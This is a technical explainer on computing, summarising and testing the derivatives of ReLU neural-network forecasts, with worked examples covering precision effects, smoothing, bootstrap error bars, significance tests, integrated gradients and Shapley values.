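Bertoin and colleagues tested the claim that ReLU inputs of exactly zero are too rare to matter. They started two networks with identical weights and trained them with SGD on the same batches of handwritten digits. The only difference was that one used ReLU'(0) = 0 and the other used ReLU'(0) = 1. The weights of the two networks stayed identical for the first 64 steps. At step 65, the input to one hidden unit was exactly zero, and the networks diverged. A repeat of the first run matched it exactly, which ruled out random variation in the software as the cause.

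Numerical precision was the cause. The smallest total in each batch was typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ in size, close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, so rounding could turn it into an exact zero. When the experiment was repeated in 64-bit arithmetic, the networks stayed identical.

They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with hidden layers of 256 units. For each set, they compared the gradients across the digit data under the two values of ReLU'(0).

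| Precision | Weight sets with any affected batch | Share of all batches affected | Median difference, relative to the gradient's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 0.05% | 117 times |
| 32-bit | 40% | 0.0002% | 25 times |
| 64-bit | 0% | 0% | none |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual setting, 40% of the networks ran into the problem somewhere in the data, but it affected only about two batches in a million. Training uses so many batches that the problem is likely to occur eventually. It is much less likely to affect the explanation of a single forecast, but the third column of results suggests that the error could be very large if it did.

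The value of ReLU'(0) also affected how well the networks learned. Bertoin and colleagues trained an image classifier ten times for each of several values, and its accuracy on new images fell once the value was more than about 0.1 away from zero. Adam reduced the effect, and batch normalisation removed it for that classifier. The standard value of 0 worked best, which is a good practical reason to keep it. These networks were all image classifiers and the derivatives were all with respect to weights, so the frequencies may differ for the input derivatives of a forecasting network.

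The theoretical bound from Lee and colleagues also rises as numerical precision falls. If every unit in a network has a bias, the share of possible weight settings at which the network has a kink is at most the number of kinks in its activation functions divided by the number of values the computer can represent. With 256 ReLU units, this is about 6 in 100 million for 32-bit numbers and 0.4% for 16-bit numbers. The bound counts all representable settings equally, but training may favour some of them.

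When explaining a forecast, it is easy to load the trained weights in 64-bit precision and compute the slopes again. This almost always removes a zero caused by rounding. A zero that remains probably comes from the data or the structure of the network.

### What is proved about SGD and Adam

Kinks also complicate the theory of training, and the known guarantees are much weaker than the success of SGD might suggest. Bertoin and colleagues adapt a theorem from Bolte and Pauwels showing that, if SGD's starting weights and step size are chosen at random, the value of ReLU'(0) has no effect on training in exact arithmetic, with probability one. The divergence at step 65 doesn't contradict this, because computers round their calculations.

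That theorem doesn't establish that training reaches a good network. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence proof for stochastic gradient descent*, prove that the expected loss of a deep ReLU network falls to zero under SGD. The proof requires learning rates that are small enough but don't shrink too quickly. It applies only when the function to be learned is constant, a case in which a forecaster would have little need for a network.

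*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves that, as ReLU networks grow wider and deeper, the probability that training with either SGD or Adam fails to reach the lowest possible loss approaches one. The simplest form of the theorem assumes that even the best weights would leave some error on the training data.

The argument depends on inactive units. Some units in the first hidden layer are likely to start with weights that make their totals negative for every training example. Such a unit always outputs zero and has a slope of zero, so the optimiser gets no gradient to move its weights. A better network could have used that unit. Do and colleagues stress that training can still succeed, because the loss it reaches may be close to the lowest possible.

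Inactive units can still affect explanations. They add nothing to the slopes on any date in the training data, but a new observation outside the range of that data, such as record-high inflation, could switch one on. That unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which may still be the random numbers the network started with, would then contribute to both the forecast and its slopes. This is a good reason to be suspicious of sensitivities that change suddenly when the data are unprecedented.

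### Exact zeros in forecasting data

Some forecasting data produce exact zeros far more often than chance would. Suppose a network reads the last 12 weeks of sales and has no biases in its first layer. If a product sold nothing in those weeks, every input is zero and so is every weighted sum in the first layer. The same happens when a program pads missing history with zeros and the padding fills the whole window. It also happens with per-window normalisation when sales are constant across the window, because subtracting the mean leaves only zeros.

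In each of these cases, the standard choice of ReLU'(0) = 0 makes the derivative zero along every path from the forecast back to the inputs, so the software reports a slope of zero for every lag, even in 64-bit arithmetic. If the first layer has more units than there are lags, the linear independence condition can't hold, so the reported slopes may not even be generalised derivatives.

Even a valid generalised derivative can mislead at a kink. Suppose a network's forecast is ReLU(0.5·x1 + 0.2·x2), where x1 is last week's sales and x2 is the previous week's. At (0, 0) the software reports slopes of zero, which is correct for a fall in sales. But sales can't fall below zero, and one extra sale last week would raise the forecast by 0.5.

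Chronopoulos and colleagues' network meets some of the conditions for this problem. They fix the first layer's biases at zero and rescale each variable so that its lowest value in the sample is exactly 0. But in the version with the overall index of policy strictness, all 36 inputs would have to be at their lowest values together for the problem to occur, which is unlikely in the middle of a pandemic. A retailer forecasting sales of thousands of slow-selling products would see input windows containing only zeros every day.

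Before trusting a slope, the analyst can find these cases by checking whether any totals are exactly zero. If any are, it is safer to raise one input by a small, realistic amount and measure the change in the forecast. Giving the first layer trainable biases also helps, because an all-zero window then usually produces nonzero totals in that layer.

### Slopes that jump from one date to the next

Exact zeros are fairly easy to detect and avoid. A bigger practical problem is that a ReLU network's slopes are constant between kinks and change abruptly at them. In the two-lag network with x2 = 0.4, the forecast is 0.714 when x1 = 0.99 and 0.717 when x1 = 1.01, but the slope for x1 is 0.6 at the first point and −0.3 at the second. Two months with almost the same data and forecast would therefore get opposite explanations of x1's effect.

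The analyst can calculate how far an input can move before this happens. At (0.8, 0.4), the second unit's total is −0.2 and rises one-for-one with x1, so the slope of 0.6 holds until x1 has risen by 0.2. In a larger network, dividing the size of each unit's total by the size of its slope gives the distance to that unit's kink, and the shortest distance in the chosen direction is the distance to the first kink. If that distance is smaller than the measurement error in the input, the exact slope on that date means little.

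Second derivatives are even less informative. Fan, Wang and Zhao (2024), in *Conditional nonparametric variable screening by neural factor regression*, point out that these derivatives are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, regardless of the relationship in the data. The network bends only at its kinks. Software that differentiates twice to measure curvature, or how one lag changes the effect of another, will therefore report zero on practically every date.

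One solution is to use a smooth activation function. *Softplus* is log(1 + exp(βz))/β, which looks like ReLU with a rounded corner. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, and a larger β makes the corner sharper. *GELU*, common in Transformers, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its slope is ½ at zero and ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13. The slope is negative when z is below about −0.75, so increasing z in that range slightly lowers the unit's output, which never happens with ReLU or softplus.

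The other solution is to keep the ReLU network and average its slopes over nearby inputs. Fan and colleagues do this with a smoothing kernel, a set of weights that gives nearer points more influence. They needed accurate derivatives for a statistical test of whether a variable adds anything to a prediction once common factors are known. Their theory shows that when the network grows with the sample, the derivatives need smoothing to reach the desired rate of convergence, although the network's own predictions do not. (A later section considers whether slopes approach the true slope at all.)

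The table shows the results of applying each method to the two-lag network near its kink, with x2 = 0.4 and the weights unchanged. The averages give equal weight to every value of x1 within 0.1 of the chosen point.

| Method | Slope at x1 = 0.99 | Slope at x1 = 1.01 | Second derivative near x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.172 | 0.128 | −2.2 |
| GELU | 0.227 | 0.214 | −0.65 |
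| Averaged ReLU slopes | 0.195 | 0.105 | −4.5 |

All three alternatives remove the jump and give broadly similar slopes. Their second derivatives differ widely, because these depend on how gradually each method rounds the corner. Doubling β would roughly double the softplus second derivative at the kink. The curvature an analyst reports from a smoothed ReLU network therefore depends partly on the choice of β or averaging width.

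Changing the activation function also changes the forecast. At the kink, softplus with β = 10 lowers the forecast from 0.72 to about 0.66, and β = 1 would change it much more. It is better to train the network with the smooth function from the start and check that it forecasts as accurately as the original on new data. The explanation then describes the network that made the forecast, and the second derivatives are at least properties of that network.

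Averaging the derivative over a range of inputs does not change the forecast, so it suits a network already in use. For one input with equal weights, it is the same calculation as a finite difference with a large step. In the previous section, a step of 0.3 gave 0.45, which was wrong as a check on the software but is the correct average slope between x1 = 0.5 and x1 = 1.1. The range should be about as wide as the changes that matter, such as the usual revision to an inflation figure. Too wide a range can hide a real turning point like the one at x1 = 1.

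Chronopoulos and colleagues smooth differently, plotting 60-day moving averages of their derivatives to reduce noise. Some of that noise may come from units switching on and off. But the moving average combines derivatives from dates with different case numbers and policies, and from networks re-estimated every seven days, so a real change in the response would appear later and more gradual than it was. Averaging over nearby inputs on each date, using that date's network, would reduce the jumps while preserving the timing of real changes.

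## Summarising derivatives and giving them error bars

A network with 36 inputs has 36 slopes on every date, so two years of daily forecasts produce more than 26,000 slopes. An analyst has to summarise them, and every summary loses some information. The summary also needs error bars, because another training run or another sample of data would have given different slopes.

### Five summary measures

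Let s_1, …, s_N be the sensitivities of the forecast to one input on N dates. The usual summaries are:

- the mean, (1/N) Σ s_t
- the mean absolute value, (1/N) Σ |s_t|
- the root mean square, √[(1/N) Σ s_t²]
- the standard deviation, which is the root mean square of the slopes after subtracting their mean
- the maximum, the largest |s_t| on any date

In the two-lag network from the earlier sections, suppose the latest value x1 is below its threshold of 1 on a third of the dates and above it on the rest. The slope for x1 is 0.6 below the threshold and −0.3 above it. The slope for x2 is always 0.3.

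| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Root mean square | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.42 | 0 |
| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The mean slope for x1 is zero because its positive and negative slopes cancel, even though the forecast responds to x1 on every date. The mean absolute value and the root mean square avoid this by dropping the sign, so they can't show the direction of the response. The root mean square also gives large slopes more weight, so a few extreme dates can dominate it. The standard deviation measures only how much the slope varies, so it is zero for x2, as it would be for an input that the network ignored. The maximum depends on a single date, which may contain a data error. Shuffling the dates would not change any of the five measures, so they can't show when the response was strong.

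Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, read the mean and standard deviation together. If both are near zero, the output doesn't depend on the input. If only the standard deviation is near zero, the relationship is linear. A large standard deviation means the relationship is nonlinear. The rule is sensible, but it covers only the inputs in the sample. If x1 had stayed below 1 on every date, its slope would have been a constant 0.6, and the two statistics would not have shown the reversal above 1.

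Horel and colleagues score each input by its root mean square slope, rescaled so that the scores of all inputs add up to 100. For recurrent networks they also score each lag, by averaging the root mean square slopes of all the series at that lag. To test the input scores on credit-card defaults, they kept the highest-scoring inputs that together made up 90% of the total, about 10 out of 23. A smaller network trained on these had an error rate of 18.5% on new data, against 18.7% for the original. Because the scores always add up to 100, a network that barely responds to any input can have the same scores as one that responds strongly.

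### Alpha-curves

The mean absolute value, the root mean square and the maximum belong to one family. Pizarroso and colleagues define the α-mean sensitivity as

[(1/N) Σ |s_t|^α]^(1/α).

Setting α = 1 gives the mean absolute value and α = 2 the root mean square. As α grows, the largest slopes count for more, and the result approaches the maximum absolute value. An *alpha-curve* plots this quantity against α, usually from 1 to 16, with the maximum marked separately at the end. For x1 in the example, the curve rises from 0.40 at α = 1 to 0.47 at α = 4 and 0.56 at α = 16, and its limit is 0.6.

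The curve never falls. If it starts low and then climbs steeply, the input matters little on most dates and a lot on a few. This helps when deciding which inputs to drop. A measure of credit stress might have almost no effect on a growth forecast except in a financial crisis, and an analyst who ranked inputs by their average slope would probably discard it.

The formula ignores signs, so an input with a slope of 0.5 on half the dates and −0.5 on the other half has a flat curve. Pizarroso and colleagues are therefore not quite right, for a finite set of dates, to state that the curve is flat only if the output is linear in the input. They acknowledge that a rising curve can come from nonlinearity in one input or from an interaction between inputs, and that outliers can distort the upper end. Their theorem assumes a smooth function, which excludes ReLU networks, but the formula needs only a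 derivative on each date.

Their main synthetic example shows why the upper end needs care. They drew 50,000 sets of inputs from a standard normal distribution and computed X1² + 2·X2 + 0.1·∛X3. X3 looked almost irrelevant by the root mean square, but its alpha-curve rose sharply beyond α = 4. They conclude that changes in X3 near zero cause large changes in the output. The slope is steep there, but it exceeds X2's slope of 2 only when X3 is within about 0.002 of zero, which happens in roughly one draw in 600. Moving X3 across that band changes the output by about 0.026, or 1% of the output's standard deviation. The slope also grows without limit as X3 approaches zero, so the maximum depends on how close the nearest draw is to zero. A steep alpha-curve is a good reason to look at the dates responsible for it, but it doesn't show that the input moved the forecast much on those dates.

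### Slopes as a time series

Another approach keeps the dates in order. In *A Time Series Approach to Explainability for Neural Nets*, Wildi and Hadji Misheva (2022) make a table with one row per date, containing the slope for each input and an intercept. The intercept is the forecast minus the sum of each slope times its input, so each row is a linear model that reproduces that date's forecast exactly. In the two-lag network, the intercept is 0 at (0.8, 0.4) and 0.9 at (1.2, 0.4).

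They applied this to networks that forecast the next day's Bitcoin return from the last six daily returns. Each network had 100 hidden units and 801 weights and biases. After averaging over 100 networks trained from different random starting weights, they found that the slopes hardly changed over time and were nearly the same for all six lags. The average forecast was close to

0.0015 + 0.065 × (sum of the last six returns).

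So the networks had, on average, learned little more than a moving-average rule. This helpful explanation would have been hard to find by looking at any single date.

The slopes did fluctuate slightly, and those for different lags moved together, with correlations of about 0.98. Wildi and Hadji Misheva conjecture that the process generating the data causes this common movement. A simpler possible explanation is the S-shaped activation function that their formulas put on the output unit. Its slope multiplies the slopes of all six lags on each date, which would make them rise and fall together whatever the data. The researchers trained the networks on data up to December 2017 and examined slopes after that date, so any change in the slopes came only from the six most recent returns.

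The fluctuations may still be useful as a signal. When the slope for the sixth lag was unusually weak, the next day's return averaged −0.51%, compared with 0.14% over all dates. The share of days with gains was about the same (51% against 52%), so the difference came mainly from the size of the gains and losses, and a few crashes could account for much of it.

### What changes when the model is re-estimated

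Many forecasters retrain their networks as new data arrive. The slope in original units can then change because the inputs have moved to a different part of the curve, training has produced new weights, or the analyst has recalculated the scaling. A plot of slopes over time mixes all three effects. To separate them, the analyst can vary one and hold the other two fixed.

Suppose a retailer forecasts sales from advertising spending x and divides x by its standard deviation m before passing it to the network. The forecast is a·ReLU(x/m) − b·ReLU(x/m − 1). The weights are a = 6 and b = 9 in January, and a = 5 and b = 8 in June.

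| Calculation | x | Weights | m | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | January | 10 | 0.60 |
| New input only | 12 | January | 10 | −0.30 |
| New weights only | 8 | June | 10 | 0.50 |
| New scaling only | 8 | January | 12.5 | 0.48 |
| June | 12 | June | 12.5 | 0.40 |

The slope fell by 0.2 between January and June, but the three separate changes are −0.9, −0.1 and −0.12, which add up to −1.12. The totals differ because the kink lies at x = m, so spending of 12 is past the kink with January's scaling but not with June's. One way to get parts that add up is to make the three changes in each of the six possible orders and average each change's contribution. Here that gives −0.43 for the input, −0.07 for the weights and +0.31 for the scaling, which add up to −0.2 apart from rounding.

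January's weights combined with June's scaling make a model that nobody trained, so that row of the table is only a diagnostic. It is cleaner to calculate the scaling once, from the first training sample, and keep it fixed so that only the inputs and weights can change.

A change due to the weights has several possible explanations. The real relationship may have changed, or the extra data may have improved the estimate of a relationship that stayed the same. The new training run may also have started from different random numbers. A reader can't tell whether a movement is larger than this kind of noise when a plot has no confidence bands, as in Chronopoulos and colleagues' study of pandemic policy.

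### Refitting with different seeds

A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order in which the training examples arrive. To see how much the seed matters, Wildi and Hadji Misheva fitted a network with one hidden unit to data in which y was x plus noise. Two random starts and a different optimiser gave weights of 5.7, −4.2 and 1.7 on the same connection, but the average squared errors were all between 0.890 and 0.899. Very different weights can therefore produce almost the same forecasts, so it makes more sense to compare runs by their slopes than by their weights.

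For their 100 Bitcoin networks, they plotted the average slope on each date with a band of two standard deviations on either side. They also divided the average by the standard deviation to get a "synthetic" t-statistic. They note in a footnote that this differs from ordinary statistical significance because the randomness comes from the starting weights, not the data.

This method makes almost no assumptions and works for any architecture, including deep ReLU networks, but it captures only the variation due to training. An ordinary linear regression gives the same coefficients with every seed, yet those coefficients can still be very uncertain in a small sample. A narrow band across seeds therefore means that the training procedure is stable, but the data may still leave the slope uncertain.

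The right width for the error bar also depends on whether the forecast being explained comes from one network or from the average of several. The slope of the average forecast is exactly the average of the networks' slopes. If individual slopes have a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, the average over 100 networks would have a standard deviation of only about 0.005. An analyst who uses a single network should report the 0.05.

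### The bootstrap for dependent data

The *bootstrap* imitates the effect of drawing a new sample. The analyst draws observations at random from the data, with replacement, retrains the network on them and records the slope, then repeats this many times. The spread of the slopes estimates the uncertainty due to the data. With time series, drawing single dates would destroy the dependence between neighbouring ones, so the usual solution is to draw blocks of consecutive dates:

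```
form the pairs (past values, later outcome) from the original series
choose fixed input points at which to compute the slopes
repeat several hundred times:
    draw blocks of consecutive pairs until the sample is full
    retrain the network on them with a new random seed
    record the slope at each fixed input point
report the middle 95% of the recorded slopes at each point
```

The analyst should form the pairs before joining the blocks. Otherwise, some input windows would run across a join and contain sequences that never occurred. In a panel of countries, each block should include every country for the same dates, so that shared shocks still occur at the same time across countries. Using a new seed each time makes the interval reflect training variation as well as sampling variation.

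The block bootstrap assumes that the relationship is stable over the sample and that dependence largely dies out within a block. Both assumptions are doubtful for a two-year pandemic sample, which may contain only a handful of separate episodes to resample. The intervals also do not correct for bias. If early stopping makes the network's slopes too flat, it will do so in every bootstrap run, and the interval will be centred in the wrong place.

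The amount of computation is a further obstacle. Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, credit White and Racine with using a bootstrap to test the inputs of a neural network in 2001, but consider the approach computationally demanding for such models. The usual theory also does not suit the slope of a ReLU network at one point well, because it generally relies on the estimate responding smoothly to small changes in the data. Suppose x1 = 1 in the two-lag network and the retrained networks place the kink slightly to either side. The recorded slopes will cluster around 0.6 and −0.3, and a 95% interval will include zero even though hardly any run produced a slope near zero. Reporting the share of runs with each sign is more informative in that case.

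### Testing whether an input matters at all

Horel and Giesecke developed a test that needs no retraining. Its null hypothesis is that the true slope for an input is zero everywhere. The test statistic is the trained network's average squared slope (the square of the root mean square), which would be zero for the true slope under this hypothesis. In practice it is never exactly zero, even for an irrelevant input, so the analyst needs to know how large it could be by chance.

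They proved that, as the sample and network grow together, the distribution of the suitably scaled statistic approaches that of a weighted mixture of chi-square variables. They offered two ways to compute this distribution, by summing a long series of terms or by simulation. The simulation generates 500 random networks of the same shape, repeatedly picks one using a random draw that mimics estimation noise, and records its average squared slope. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

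They simulated 250 data sets, each with eight inputs and 100,000 training observations. The formula was 8 + X1² + X2·X3 + cos(X4) + exp(X5·X6) + 0.1·X7, so X8 was irrelevant. The test detected all seven relevant inputs every time. An ordinary t-test in a linear regression reliably found only X7, because the slopes of the other six relevant inputs are positive in some places and negative in others and cancel on average, as they do for x1 in the two-lag network.

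The results for X8 were less reassuring. A test at the 5% level should wrongly flag it in about 5% of data sets, but the rate was 35% with the series method and 0% with the random networks. Horel and Giesecke describe the 0% rate as perfect, but it suggests that the threshold was too high. That does no harm with 100,000 observations and very little noise, but with a few hundred months of economic data, the test could easily miss inputs that matter.

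The theory has several conditions that deep forecasting networks don't meet:

- The observations are independent. Input windows for consecutive dates share all but one of their values per series.
- The network has one hidden layer with a bounded S-shaped activation function. The proof needs a limit on how complex the set of possible networks can be, and the best bounds known for deep networks exceed it. ReLU is also unbounded.
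- Training comes very close to the best fit available to the network. Do and colleagues' results on ReLU networks, described in the previous section, show that this isn't guaranteed.

Even where the conditions hold, convergence is slow. With 36 inputs, the theorem's rate implies that halving the network's estimation error requires more than 15 times as much data, compared with four times for regression coefficients.

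A significant result shows only that the true slope is nonzero somewhere, not where, in which direction or by how much. When Horel and Giesecke applied the test to 76,247 house sales in a Californian county, all but four of the 68 inputs were significant. Those sales took place between 1970 and 2017, so it is doubtful that they were independent.

Other tests relax some of the conditions. Mandel and Barnett's *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* also uses partial derivatives but finds the threshold by shuffling data, so it can handle a variety of networks. It has one test for any association and another for a nonlinear one. However, ordinary shuffling treats observations as interchangeable, which they are not in a time series. *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (2024) can test the gradient over all the data, within a region or at a single point.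 The single-point test is closest to what a forecaster usually wants to know, which is whether a lag mattered on a particular date. As with any Bayesian method, the result depends partly on prior assumptions, in this case about the weights.

### Debiased estimates of an average slope

Training methods such as early stopping and weight penalties improve forecasts by making the network less responsive to noise. They can also flatten its slopes, and averaging over many dates does not remove this bias. *Debiased machine learning* uses the network's forecast errors to correct the average slope.

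Let x be the input of interest, z the other inputs, f̂ the trained network and p(x | z) the probability density of x given z. The corrected estimate is the average over dates of

∂f̂/∂x − ρ(x, z) · (y − f̂), where ρ = ∂ log p(x | z)/∂x.

The function ρ measures how quickly the likelihood of x changes as x increases. If x is normally distributed with mean μ(z) and variance σ², then −ρ is (x − μ)/σ². The correction is therefore positive when the network tends to forecast too low on dates when x is higher than the other inputs would suggest. A slope that is too flat would produce this pattern.

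For example, suppose y = 0.5x plus noise, x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the network has learned a slope of only 0.3. Its errors are then 0.2x plus noise. The average of x times the error is 0.2, and adding it to 0.3 gives the true slope of 0.5. In general, the correction equals the average gap between the true slope and the network's slope, provided the density falls to zero at the edges of the range. This follows from integration by parts.

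In practice the analyst must also estimate ρ, and trains both models on one part of the data and computes the average on another. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so the standard error can still be usable even if both models converge fairly slowly. *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning* (2023) warns that the derivative itself is hard to estimate. Popular tree-based methods are useless for estimating it because their predictions are flat between jumps.

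A simpler version assumes that the outcome y is θ·x plus an unknown function of the other inputs, z. The analyst predicts both y and x from z, then regresses the errors in predicting y on the errors in predicting x, without differentiating a network. According to *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024), the resulting θ is a positively weighted average of the true slopes even if the real relationship is more complicated. The weights are larger where z leaves much of x unexplained, so θ can differ from the plain average of the slopes over dates.

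The standard errors capture sampling variation in the average, but the theory behind them often assumes independent observations. *Double Machine Learning for Static Panel Models with Fixed Effects* (Clarke and Polselli, 2023) extends the method to panels that follow many individuals over time. It assumes that the individuals are independent, which is hard to defend for a few closely linked economies. It also assumes that past outcomes and treatments have no effect on current ones, which rules out the lagged effects a forecasting network is meant to learn.

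Theory for time series is less developed but improving. *Inference on Time Series Nonparametric Conditional Moment Restrictions Using General Sieves* (2023) derives convergence rates that cover deep neural networks when the dependence between observations fades as they get further apart. Such rates are one ingredient of a valid standard error for an average slope, but they describe idealised estimators whose size grows with the sample at a prescribed rate, not a particular network trained with Adam and stopped early. *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks* (2026) deals directly with ReLU networks and time series, but it addresses uncertainty in predictions, and a narrow interval around a forecast does not guarantee a similarly narrow interval for its slope.

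Debiasing also doesn't stop positive and negative slopes from cancelling in the average. If the true slopes for x1 were 0.6 on a third of dates and −0.3 on the rest, a perfect estimate of the average would be zero with a small standard error. The analyst can estimate separate averages for groups of dates defined by the other inputs, such as months of high unemployment. Splitting the dates by x1 itself is harder, because the density of x1 within each group doesn't fall to zero at the cut-off, so the formula needs an extra term there.

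## Large changes, thresholds and interactions

Even a slope with a tiny standard error can be misleading about the effect of a large change. In the two-lag network, raising x1 from 0.8 to 1.4 while x2 stays at 0.4 leaves the forecast at 0.60, although the slope of 0.6 at the starting point implies an increase of 0.36. The forecast rises to 0.72 at x1 = 1, where the second unit switches on, and then falls back. The slope correctly describes very small changes from 0.8, but a change of 0.6 needs a different calculation.

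### Realistic changes instead of tiny ones

The most direct approach is to change the input by a realistic amount h and rerun the network:

f(x1 + h, x2) − f(x1, x2)

*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends the *forward marginal effect* over the derivative. This is the change in the forecast when an input moves by a chosen step from its current value. People usually read a derivative as the change in the prediction for a one-unit increase, so they choose a step size of one unit without noticing. In one of the paper's examples, the error from this reading is almost as large as the actual change in the prediction. Computing forward marginal effects takes two forecasts for the first input and one more for each further input.

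The analyst has to choose h. *fmeffects* (2023), which presents an R package for these calculations, suggests a natural unit, such as one kilogram of body weight, or one standard deviation if no unit stands out. For a time series, the standard deviation of the month-to-month changes usually works better than that of the levels. For example, inflation may have ranged from 0% to 10% over fifty years, but it rarely moves three points in a month.

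A finite change compares only the two endpoints. Moving x1 from 0.8 to 1.4 gives zero, which is also what a network that ignored x1 would give. The R package therefore reports a non-linearity measure, which compares the forecasts along the path with a straight line between the endpoints. It works like R²:

1 − (mean squared gap between forecast and line) / (variance of the forecast along the path)

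A value of 1 means that the path is straight. A negative value means that the line fits worse than the average forecast on the path. The measure is 1 between 0.8 and 1.0 but −3 between 0.8 and 1.4, a clear sign that the forecast changes along the longer path in ways the zero does not show.

### Thresholds

A threshold is easy to see when the analyst plots the slopes against the input instead of against time. For x1, the slopes form one band at 0.6 and another at −0.3, with a break at x1 = 1. To see how the threshold affects the forecast, the analyst can plot a *response curve* by holding the other inputs at their values on a given date and computing the forecast as one input v varies across its range. This needs no baseline and takes one forecast per point.

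To summarise many dates, the analyst can average the curves. The result is a *partial dependence* plot:

PD(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, z_t)

Here z_t stands for the other inputs on date t. With 500 dates and 20 points on the curve, the plot takes 10,000 forecasts. *Accumulated local effects* need only about 1,000. The analyst divides the range of the input into intervals and groups the dates by the interval in which the input fell. For each interval, the analyst averages the change in the forecast from one end to the other over the dates in that group, then adds up the averages from left to right.

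García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, consider accumulated local effects more reliable than partial dependence for economic data, because partial dependence can combine input values that never occur together. They note that researchers have used accumulated local effects to find thresholds in volatility forecasts. Both methods average over dates, so opposite responses can cancel, as they do in a mean slope. Drawing a few individual curves on the same plot would reveal this.

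### Saturation

The partial derivative of a forecast with respect to an input can be zero even when that input accounts for the whole forecast. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. Electricity demand might respond to rising temperature in this way, levelling off once every air conditioner is running. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, but changing x to 0 would lower the forecast from 1 to 0.

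Saturation shows up as a near-zero slope on a date when both the input and the forecast are far from their usual levels. A modest finite change, such as lowering x from 2 to 1.5, won't reveal it because the forecast stays the same. The change has to bring the input back to a normal value.

Multiplying the input by its slope, the simple attribution from the first section, takes only one backward pass, but it fails here too. The input is 2 and the slope is 0, so the attribution is 0. In the two-lag network at (1.4, 0.4), the method gives −0.42 for x1 and 0.12 for x2, which add up to −0.30, while the forecast is 0.60.

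*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The attribution to input j is

(x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. Integrated gradients are *complete*, which means the attributions always add up to the forecast minus the forecast at the baseline.

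For the move from (0.8, 0.4) to (1.4, 0.4) in the two-lag network, the slope for x1 is 0.6 on the first third of the path and −0.3 on the rest:

0.6 × (⅓ × 0.6 − ⅔ × 0.3) = 0

So integrated gradients return zero for x1, even though the slope with respect to x1 is nonzero wherever the derivative exists. Completeness requires this result, because only x1 changed and the forecast is the same at the baseline and the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), x1's attribution for the same forecast is 0.48.

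The right baseline therefore depends on what the forecaster wants to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one at which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image for an object classifier. A forecaster could reasonably use last month's inputs to explain why the forecast has changed since then, or average inputs to explain why it is unusually high. An input of zero may represent an ordinary day in standardised data but an impossible one in the original units.

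The method takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per forecast, according to its inventors. With 50 equal steps and the slope taken at the end of each, the attribution to x1 for the move from 0.8 to 1.4 is −0.007 instead of 0. Completeness makes such errors easy to find, because the analyst can compare the sum of the attributions with the actual difference between the forecasts.

A trend or a seasonal pattern is often a more natural unit of explanation than a single lag. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) extends integrated gradients to these components and uses them to explain forecasts from a foundation model, a large network that can forecast new series without further training.

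### Interactions

Two inputs interact when the response to one depends on the level of the other. In the two-lag network at (−0.5, 0.4), the first unit's total is −0.3 and the forecast is zero. Raising only x1 to −0.3 or only x2 to 0.8 brings the total to −0.1, so the forecast stays at zero. Raising both brings the total to 0.1 and the forecast to 0.06. Both slopes at the starting point are zero, as are the forecast changes from raising each input alone.

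A slope for x1 that varies with x2 is one sign of an interaction. To measure the interaction directly, the analyst can compute four forecasts:

f(both changed) − f(only x1 changed) − f(only x2 changed) + f(neither changed)

The result here is 0.06, so the whole change comes from the combination. As explained earlier, a ReLU network's second derivatives would miss this.

*Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide such a joint change between the inputs. The analyst moves the inputs from the baseline to their actual values one at a time and records how much the forecast changes at each step. Averaging over every possible order gives each input's share. If x1 moves first, it gets 0 and x2 gets 0.06. If x2 moves first, the shares are reversed, so each input's Shapley value is 0.03. For p inputs, the formula is

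φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes j, and v(S) is the forecast with the inputs in S at their actual values and the others at the baseline. SHAP, the most popular software for these calculations, usually averages v(S) over a sample of past inputs instead of a single baseline. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for tabular data, uses a sample of 200.

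Shapley values are complete too, and integrated gradients also give 0.03 to each input in this example, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose a shop forecasts its sales as the smaller of its orders and its stock, with orders of 1, stock of 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients attribute the whole forecast to orders, because orders limit sales all along the path. Shapley values attribute ½ to each input, because neither produces any sales without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function, concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their type with certain desirable properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original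 uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restore uniqueness by assuming different sets of properties.

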